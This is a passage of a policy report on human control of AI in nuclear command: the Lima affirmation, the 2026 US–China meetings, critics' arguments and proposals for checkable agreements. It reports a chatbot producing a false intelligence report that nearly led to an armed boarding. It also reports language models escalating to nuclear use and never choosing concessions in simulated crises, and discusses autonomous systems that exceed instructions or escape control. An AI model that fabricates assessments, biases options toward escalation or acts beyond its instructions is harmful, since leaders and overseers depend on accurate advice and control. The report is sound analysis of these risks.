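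Russia wrote in its report that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation). It also referred to strict oversight by the highest political and military leaders. A decisive role may not be the same as control, and Russia has objected to more precise terms in international texts. France referred back to its 2022 commitment.

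India and Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, have made similar statements. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which is close to the Lima wording. India never joined the treaty, so it had no conference report to file and could have stayed silent. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports human control over nuclear-use decisions and urged all nuclear states to endorse it. The Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

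Seven states have now said something similar, each in its own words, but it is hard to say how much of this Lima caused. Britain, France and the United States had made a longer promise two years before, and Pakistan had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which contains the longer wording, two months before Biden and Xi met. India's statement came after Lima but does not refer to it. In July 2026, after the review conference, the Association described the result as a "broad but loose consensus". It found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice. The prediction that the affirmation would lead to further work on its subject had fared badly by then.

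### What each side reported from the 2026 meetings

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI became a larger subject each time. At the first meeting, in Beijing on 13–15 May, they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI issues into "a more pragmatic framework". Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Dialogue can produce information without inspection because officials who meet regularly learn which questions the other side is ready to answer.

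The second meeting took place in Washington on 23–25 September. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi instead spoke of making sure AI develops under human control. Afterwards, both governments announced a dialogue on the technology and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which match almost word for word except for what they call the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" (SI), the term Trump prefers, and Beijing wrote of AI. A Chinese spokesperson said China respects the American choice of term, as Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, but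 China hasn't adopted it.

A larger difference is that the Chinese readout of the talks, as quoted by War on the Rocks, includes the line "AI must be kept under human control", while the White House passages quoted there and in the other reports don't mention human control. The magazine regards the Chinese line as an echo of Lima. Neither side's reported list of results repeats the nuclear sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Beijing's list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The only nuclear item in the summary by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026), concerns Iran.

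The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, led to the boldest American claim but left the least written documentation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports three versions of his claim that differ in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Read literally, the first version allows machines to make military decisions as long as a person takes some part. The other two cover only major actions or operations.

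The Chinese account is more general and doesn't mention military decisions. Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua. VOA, the American state broadcaster, noted that the agreement Bessent described was not in any written statement released after the talks.

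| Meeting | What American officials reported | What China reported |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 23–25 September | In writing: an SI dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for SI incidents | In writing: an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for AI incidents; human control of AI in general |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Orally: human involvement in major military action (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) | In writing: human control of AI in general |

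There are two plausible explanations for the gap in November. The presidents may have agreed on something about military AI in conversation that neither staff wrote down. Or Bessent may have presented Xi's general statement about human control as a military commitment, which was a better result to announce on television. Bessent was in a position to know, because he was at Trump's side as the meeting opened, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but he also had a reason to present the trip as a success. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. If the first is, the agreement is broader than Lima because it also covers conventional operations, but its wording is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

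Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week. Bilateral guardrails need not contradict that, but the two statements leave Chinese negotiators with little idea of what Washington will ask for.

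On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Putin, and the three issued a joint text. The four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) include fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The last reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It does not mention AI or human control.

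The omission of the Lima sentence from the Shenzhen declaration is probably the best single piece of evidence against a generous reading of Lima. The three governments did repeat the sentence about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985 and five governments repeated in January 2022. Its reuse shows that an unverifiable sentence can last for decades if leaders keep finding it useful. Including the Lima sentence would have been easy. It was two years and three days old, two of the three governments present had already affirmed it, and the third had written something similar that spring. The omission is not conclusive, because the declaration was short and covered unrelated subjects, and Russia dislikes most wording about human control. Still, if Washington or Beijing had regarded the sentence as something to build on, this was a natural occasion to use it.

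### What the dialogue and the incident channel have done

The new dialogue grew out of trade talks. Days before the September summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during those consultations, which may be why both governments later wrote of a "next" exchange. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that exchange for November.

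In a speech about a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each side would also use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He had earlier suggested protocols for AI agents that escape control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are mostly dangers from civilian AI. Nuclear command could come up in discussions of human judgment, but no official has said publicly that it will.

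By late November there were few results. When the presidents met on 19 November, officials still had to settle how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. The accounts of the trip by KJZZ and VOA mention neither a session of the dialogue nor a message on the channel. The governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the November exchange. So the two governments had agreed to have a channel but had not yet set it up. Trump and Xi's next chance to announce more was their fourth meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in December.

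The armed forces have gone slightly further on a separate track. In September the two governments also agreed to complete a memorandum on military crisis communication, and a working group of defence officials first met in Washington on 2–3 November. The Pentagon said the participants discussed ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details of any agreement. UA.News mentions no discussion of AI there. This group is closer to the Cold War model than the AI dialogue is, because it brings together the officers who would have to communicate in a crisis. If a false warning reached an American or Chinese command post, they would need a working line more than an affirmation of human control.

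In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. By that standard, two months without a reported message proves little. The American–Soviet hotline was four years old when the 1967 war gave the two governments a serious reason to use it.

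## The case that it rules out what nobody plans and allows what is dangerous

Critics of the Lima affirmation mostly agree with what it says. They object that it rules out letting a machine decide to launch, which neither government has shown any sign of wanting to do, and does not cover the software a leader may rely on to learn whether an attack is under way. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the idea of "giving the nuclear launch codes to ChatGPT" a misleading caricature of the problem. He is more concerned with the many possible uses that fall between that absurd case and trivial ones such as auto-complete in a word processor.

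### How a human decision can rest on a machine's error

The argument has five steps:

1. A president who believes that missiles are on their way has only a few minutes to choose a response.
2. In that time the president can't study sensor readings, and has to act on a warning, an assessment and a set of options that others have prepared.
3. AI can shape all three, and it can be wrong in ways that nobody notices in time.
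4. People under stress tend to accept a computer's output.
5. A president may therefore order a launch in answer to an attack that isn't happening. A human made the decision, so the country has kept its word.

The last step follows from the wording, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The first two steps apply to a leader who wants to launch on warning, and matter much less to one willing to wait for the first explosions, as Chinese leaders traditionally planned to do. Most of the dispute is therefore about steps 3 and 4, which are claims about what militaries build and how people behave.

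Lin imagines a chain of command with no people in it that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. He argues that this would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the leader would have nothing to go on except what the system supplied. Britain's promise of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would seem to permit this arrangement, and so would the Lima affirmation. The longer wording that Britain adopted with France and the United States a month later seems to forbid it, because it also requires human involvement in informing the decision. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data.

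Shanahan worries more about software that nobody in the command post knows about. He calls the Lima consensus encouraging but thinks it "overshadows" the harder problem of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. If several AI systems use one another's output, a small error in one can grow into a large one. Rivals could also interfere, for example by faking a video of a general or planting text that distorts an automated summary. He expects AI agents, which act on their own across computer networks, to make such effects harder to predict.

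He gives no evidence that the affirmation has drawn attention away from any of this, and the Trump administration kept the word "informing" in its own promise in 2026, which is some evidence against it. Shanahan does record an earlier retreat, but it happened before the Lima meeting, so the affirmation can't have caused it. The State Department's draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included the longer formula about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons at all.

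In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) identifies a different gap. Washington and Beijing have both endorsed human control, but they disclose such different amounts about their NC3 that she finds it hard to tell at which stages of a nuclear decision that control would apply. China has not made clear what it means by human control. She also takes the broader wording of China's 2025 white paper as a sign that its position may change.

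She finds an ambiguity in the American position too. The United States promises human *control* over nuclear decisions but only human *judgement* over the use of force with conventional weapons, and some aircraft can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. Her examples of American systems that use or may use AI include sensor pods for the B-52H bomber. If software on such an aircraft picks out a target, the standard that applies may depend on which kind of weapon the aircraft is carrying.

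AI can also raise nuclear risk when it isn't part of a nuclear system. Lin's example is an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. The country that loses them might also use them for its nuclear forces, and might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Lin and Shanahan both worry about AI that helps a rival find submarines or mobile missile launchers, since a government that fears losing those weapons has more reason to use them early. SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI outside nuclear systems could shorten the time leaders have in a crisis. The Lima affirmation doesn't cover any of these cases, but a rule on NC3 software wouldn't either, so they are a weaker objection to the affirmation's wording than Lin's automated chain.

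It is hard to establish how much AI the warning and planning process already contains. STRATCOM has said more about its own use of AI since Shanahan reported no evidence of plans to build it into NC3. In March 2026 its commander, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyse large streams of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The statement indicates that STRATCOM already uses AI, but not whether any of this data bears on attack warning.

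### How strong automation bias is

Step 4 relies on automation bias. Lin writes that people "often exhibit undue deference" to computers, citing a web page from the consultancy Deloitte and a column in Forbes. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, lists the bias among the dangers but cites no study of it. Neither writer reports an experiment in which trained warning officers, let alone a head of state, had to accept or reject an automated warning. The bias is plausible, but they don't establish how strong it would be in the few people whose reactions would matter. An officer who has watched a system fail might instead dismiss a correct warning.

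SIPRI claims more specifically that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. If the system gave its reasons, an adviser might spot a bad one. Without them, a leader can only trust or overrule a recommendation to launch, and a leader who overrules one based on a correct warning may lose the land-based missiles.

Even a mild bias would matter, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100,000 harmless events, such as test launches and pieces of debris, for every real attack. A warning system that wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000 and catches 99% of attacks would raise about ten false alarms for every true one, so any single alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. But a president who hears that the system is wrong about one event in 10,000 may feel almost certain that an alarm is real.

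If a second sensor that works on a different principle also catches 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a hundred, an alarm that both sensors support has about a 91% chance of being real. This holds only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If the same bad input reaches both, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 9%. Lin worries that if AI integrates all the warning data, officers would receive one confident conclusion and might struggle to tell whether it came from two independent sources or from one mistake counted twice.

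### What people did in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 the training tape described earlier put a large Soviet attack on American warning screens. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no proof. He later said he didn't expect a real American first strike to consist of five missiles and didn't fully trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket engines.

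A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence institution, draws the usual lesson from the Petrov incident, that human judgement kept a computer error from leading to a nuclear exchange. It adds that the systems now entering service in all nine nuclear-armed states are faster and more opaque than Petrov's console, and that their designers built them to shorten the time between detection and decision. That claim goes well beyond the public evidence because, as Lin notes, outsiders don't know how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command.

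The critics could strengthen their case by pointing to the jobs these people held. No president or general secretary caught either error. The American officers were checking a warning and Petrov was assessing one, so all of them were informing a decision that somebody else would have made. A government could give Petrov's job to a trained classifier and still comply with the Lima affirmation, as long as its leader kept the final choice. The 2022 wording would rule this out, at least if the government admitted that the job was critical.

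Two incidents are weak evidence for human judgement in general, though. A person probably caused the 1979 alarm by loading the tape, before other people caught the error. Another officer in Petrov's position might have passed the warning to his superiors. The Soviet case also supports defenders of AI, because a better system might have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm.

### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

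More recently, the false report mentioned earlier brought the United States and China close to war, according to War on the Rocks. The claim comes from a CNN exclusive of 18 September by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retell CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

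During the American war with Iran, a special operations analyst gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including details from its manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for making nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to write this up in the format of a standard report, and the military circulated it as ordinary intelligence.

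Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called it off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

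War on the Rocks therefore bases its claim on a real report, but it repeats the most dramatic phrase without the context. One unnamed source said the false report "almost started a war". The operation was a boarding, which would have been a serious incident, but whether it would have led to war is a guess. Nobody in the published accounts mentions a nuclear alert or a decision about nuclear weapons, and the only nuclear element in the story is the imaginary cargo.

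Even so, this is the closest public match to what Shanahan had warned about the year before. An analyst used a language model outside the nuclear system, and the people who read the result didn't know a model had been used. If a crisis had been under way, a report like this could have reached a president deciding how far to escalate.

The case also suggests that the longer 2022 wording might not solve the problem. An analyst wrote the report, officers read it and commanders planned the operation, so a requirement of human involvement would have been met, yet the error still nearly led to an armed boarding. A person eventually caught it, but there was time for a second look because a ship takes days to cross an ocean. There might not be time after a missile warning. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, and some officials said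 that rapid adoption of the tools was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2024, using language models that are now old, raised concerns about the options an AI system might offer. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario, and very sensitive to how it was framed. Payne (2026) summarises both studies in *AI Arms and Influence* and argues that single decisions and simplified pay-offs can't capture a crisis in which each side learns about the other.

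Payne, who works at King's College London, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The thirty options, described in words, ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

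The number people usually quote from the study is 95%. In Payne's overview of the results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear *signalling*, such as raising alert levels or making threats. That is 20 of the 21 games. His figures for the higher thresholds are lower and differ by model:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
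|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These are shares of each model's own appearances, apparently fourteen per model if both sides of its game against itself count. On that assumption, models crossed the tactical threshold 32 times out of 42, so at least one side crossed it in 16 or more of the 21 games. Payne seems to count the highest rung a side reached, so a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike may count as having crossed the tactical threshold. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, both times after the model had already chosen very extreme options.

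These percentages don't measure how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders who made the decisions themselves, with no president to persuade, no staff who could object, and no real cities at stake. No people played the same games, so the study can't show whether humans would have been more restrained. Every game ended with a decisive winner, which may have led the models to treat any concession as a defeat. The sample is small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

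Some of the results still apply to an AI adviser, mainly because they show how much the models' output depended on the situation. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Payne cautions that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the other details. But a model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure might give quite different advice during a missile warning, when there is always a deadline.

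The models' judgements of their opponents got worse in the same conditions. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh turn of twelve and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. An analyst who had asked Claude to assess GPT-5.2's intentions at that point would have received a well-argued but wrong answer.

Two findings bear on Kimball's fear that a commander might receive a menu of options from an algorithm. Eight of the thirty options open to the models involved some concession, and no model ever chose one. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If a model that drafts options has the same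 tendency, the president might never see a compromise on the list, and its absence would be hard to notice. In another game GPT-5.2 described a plan for multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A president who read only that summary might not grasp the scale of the plan.

The study is a good reason to test such systems under time pressure before anyone uses them for advice. It is much weaker evidence that leaders would follow bad advice, so the argument still depends on automation bias, for which the evidence is weak.

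### Whether AI would give leaders better warning

People who favour AI in warning systems can accept most of this and reply that AI should be compared with existing systems, which have already produced dangerous false alarms. Shanahan himself lists possible stabilising uses of AI, such as better early warning and more consistent tracking of a rival's forces. Lin thinks AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, but says it could also produce more false indications of attack. The European Leadership Network (2025) expects some benefit for intelligence collection and situational awareness, but weighs this against what it calls grave risks from unreliable and opaque systems.

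Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance would benefit nuclear states that distrust one another, because their leaders would have more credible information about each other's intentions. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Saalman reports no test supporting either claim. The claims matter because Beijing is thought to be developing new warning radars and satellites, and a government that expects AI to make these systems safer has little reason to forgo it.

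AI may not give leaders more time to decide. If software cuts three minutes from the assessment, the president could have three more minutes to think, or the armed forces could plan to act three minutes sooner. Kimball expects faster action, because faster processing makes a higher tempo of operations possible. American officials often describe the benefit of AI as being faster than the enemy. A government could settle the matter by requiring in its procedures that any time saved go to the leader, but none has publicly promised this.

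Lin offers more practical criteria. He considers a use less risky if, among other things, mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the output, and somebody can check it against a known truth. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail meets all three criteria. Planning a cruise missile's route years before a war meets them fairly well, because planners have time to check the result. Deciding whether a cluster of signals is a real attack meets them badly, since a mistake could kill millions of people, officers have only minutes, and no government has data from a real nuclear attack to test against. Recommending a response may be worse still, because no test can establish in advance which response is right. The benefits that defenders are most confident about, in maintenance and security, therefore come mostly from uses that critics don't object to.

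### Whether a rule on informing uses would be workable

The remaining reply is that the critics have identified a danger but not a rule that would remove it. Taken literally, a ban on AI that informs nuclear decisions would cover auto-complete in an analyst's word processor and general-purpose software for sorting satellite photographs. A ban that applied only within NC3 would miss the case of the Chinese ship, because the analyst in that case was working outside the nuclear system. A ban limited to "critical" uses would have the same weakness as the 2022 wording. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on how to define it or put it into practice. A ban might also do harm, for example by stopping a country with poor sensors from using software that would filter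 out a reflection off clouds.

This is a strong argument against a general ban, but the critics mostly don't ask for one. Shanahan says he does not aim to halt the adoption of AI, though he thinks some uses may turn out to need an outright ban. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, and proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. In his July speech, he said more specifically that early-warning algorithms should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that states should not use AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.

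Those rules are much clearer than a ban on informing. However, the first would not stop a president from acting on a false warning, because people could still pass the warning on. The second would keep AI out of drafting nuclear options, where Payne's results are most worrying, but would sacrifice whatever speed and accuracy the software would have added.

Shanahan's minimum demand, that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, may be the easiest to defend. It prohibits nothing, and officers could follow it without agreeing on what "control" means. In the case of the Chinese ship, a note at the top of the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo would probably have prompted the closer look before the aircraft took off. A disclosure rule would need an exception for trivial uses, and analysts in a hurry might ignore it. It would also help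 far less in the minutes after a missile warning, when an officer might have no time to act on the disclosure.

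## The case for a checkable agreement

Shanahan's disclosure rule would operate inside one government, and a rival couldn't tell whether anyone followed it. Advocates of a checkable agreement want duties that governments owe each other, worded precisely enough for each side to recognise a breach by the other. They generally welcome the Lima affirmation but object that two governments could both comply with it while running very different systems.

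### A shared definition of human control

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of proposals, one by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow there, and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants the US and Chinese governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

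If one government took "control" to mean that its leader must see warnings from two independent sensors, and the other took it to mean that an officer can press a cancel button, both could truthfully say they keep the Lima affirmation. Under a shared definition based on the two sensors, relying on the cancel button alone would be a breach. An outsider still couldn't see the breach, but an inspector would know what to look for. A definition based on procedures, such as how many people take part and for how long, would probably be easier to check than one based on how well the leader understands the machine, because procedures leave written orders and staff rotas.

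The dialogue's record shows how slow this work is. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025), so they produced parallel American and Chinese glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) dates the first edition to August 2024 and records nine more terms added in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Jiang himself writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers need to study how militaries use AI before anyone can say what meaningful human control looks like in practice.

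Russia objects that international law doesn't clearly define "meaningful human control". This is a reasonable worry, because each side could accuse the other of breaching a vague treaty and nobody could settle the dispute. Jiang's proposal would address it by defining the term. But a government could avoid the discussion indefinitely by refusing to talk about the term until someone defines it.

A numerical definition would create its own problem. If it required ten minutes of deliberation, an American president with only the seven minutes allowed in Blair's timetable would breach it. As long as Washington keeps the option of launching on warning, it can accept only a definition that its present system already meets.

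### Firebreaks, reports and audits

Kimball asks the major nuclear-armed states for a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement, to keep "effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons". "Any decision" would include later launches in a nuclear war, while the Lima wording leaves it unclear whether those are covered. "Effective" seems meant to exclude an officer who approves whatever the screen shows, though Kimball doesn't define it. A binding agreement would also outlast the leaders who signed it, but it would not make a breach easier for outsiders to detect.

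Kimball's automated "firebreaks" against AI-enabled escalation would change more. They resemble the "tripwires" that arms control experts recommended to the American AI commission in 2021. Kimball leaves the design to technical talks. In one possible version, engineers would list the dangerous actions, such as raising a missile's alert level, changing its target or sending a launch order. The equipment that performs these actions would reject any instruction without a code that a person had entered on a separate device with no connection to the AI system. If planning software sent an instruction by itself, the equipment would block it and record the attempt.

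Unlike the Lima sentence, a firebreak of this kind would cover steps before and after the leader's decision. It would also be a piece of equipment that a government either installed or didn't. A government would breach the agreement by leaving the equipment out or by building a second route to the launchers that bypassed it. Satellites couldn't detect either breach, and a visitor who watched the equipment work at one command post wouldn't know whether it worked at the others.

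Firebreaks also don't protect against bad information. In the case of the Chinese ship, people wrote, read and acted on the false report, so a block on machine actions would not have applied. Kimball's other proposals come closer to addressing this. He wants military officials to report regularly on the AI-assisted tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they have reduced the risks, with independent audits to check what they do in practice. Outsiders could tell if a government failed to file a report, but they couldn't tell if a report left something out unless the auditors had real access, and Kimball doesn't say who the auditors would be.

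He presents these steps as following from an appeal that a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued from Rome in July 2026. By his account, the group recommended that governments act now to avoid "the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations", with help from researchers and the companies that develop advanced AI. This goes beyond the Lima affirmation by covering nuclear operations as a whole and giving companies a part. But it is hard to say what would breach it, because no government will describe its own integration of AI as reckless, and an outsider who suspected recklessness would have no threshold to cite. The appeal may still pressure governments to negotiate something more exact.

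### Cyberattacks on command systems, and a hotline

The Lima sentence and the longer 2022 wording cover only what a state does with its own nuclear forces. Sisson and Jiang also want limits on what AI may do to a rival's. In their scenario, an autonomous system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and then interferes with a rival's nuclear command network. The rival has minutes to decide whether this is an attack.

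Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

The victim of such an attack is more likely to detect it than a foreign observer is to discover that a firebreak is missing, because the evidence is in the victim's own network. But the rule depends on whether a person started the attack, and the victim can't learn that from the intrusion. Both proposals, as Reuters describes them, would also allow a government to order such an attack deliberately. A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3 would be easier to check, since the victim would need to show only that an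 intrusion happened and who was behind it. Intelligence agencies would probably resist a ban that broad, because breaking into a network to spy on it can look much like preparing to disable it.

Jiang's hotline is meant for the minutes after an incident. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a dedicated military line, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. A government that didn't answer a call would be breaking the agreement, and the caller would know at once.

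Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, notes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A hotline for events that unfold in minutes would therefore need officers with standing permission to send a few standard messages, like the staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Even then, a government that had attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident.

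Some people who favour the US–China talks think red lines are too much to ask for now. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the two governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, among other things. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports his suggestions but argues that the list goes beyond what anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. Neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals when Reuters reported on them in mid-September.

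### What the General Assembly asked for

The nearest thing to an official text that turns the principle into duties is resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its preamble takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The four operative paragraphs go further:

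1. The Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't done so to publish policies that affirm this and put it into operation, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without harm to national security, about how they implement these policies.
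3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, the 81st, in 2026.

Paragraph 1 of the resolution covers whole command systems, not only the decision. The word "including" means that it also applies to a launcher that fires by fixed rules without AI, while the Lima context leaves room for argument about that case. But like the Lima sentence, the resolution doesn't define control. It has no inspectors and no legal force. Publication, in paragraph 2, is the only duty whose neglect outsiders could see.

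The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The reasons in the table come from Mennesson and Harjani's January 2026 paper for RSIS, and the last column gives each state's own statements.

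| State | Vote | Reason reported | Its own position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Text omits AI's possible benefits for NC3 | Human in the loop "in all cases" |
| Britain | Against | Same | Human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions |
| France | Against | Same | Same as Britain |
| Russia | Against | Premature before the nuclear-weapon states have discussed it | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
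| China | Abstained | "Similar" to the other recognised nuclear states | Lima affirmation; weapons under human control |
| India | Abstained | None reported | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Text omits risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run and disclose their systems | Supports human control of nuclear use |
| Israel | Against | None reported | None known |
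| North Korea | Against | None reported | None known |

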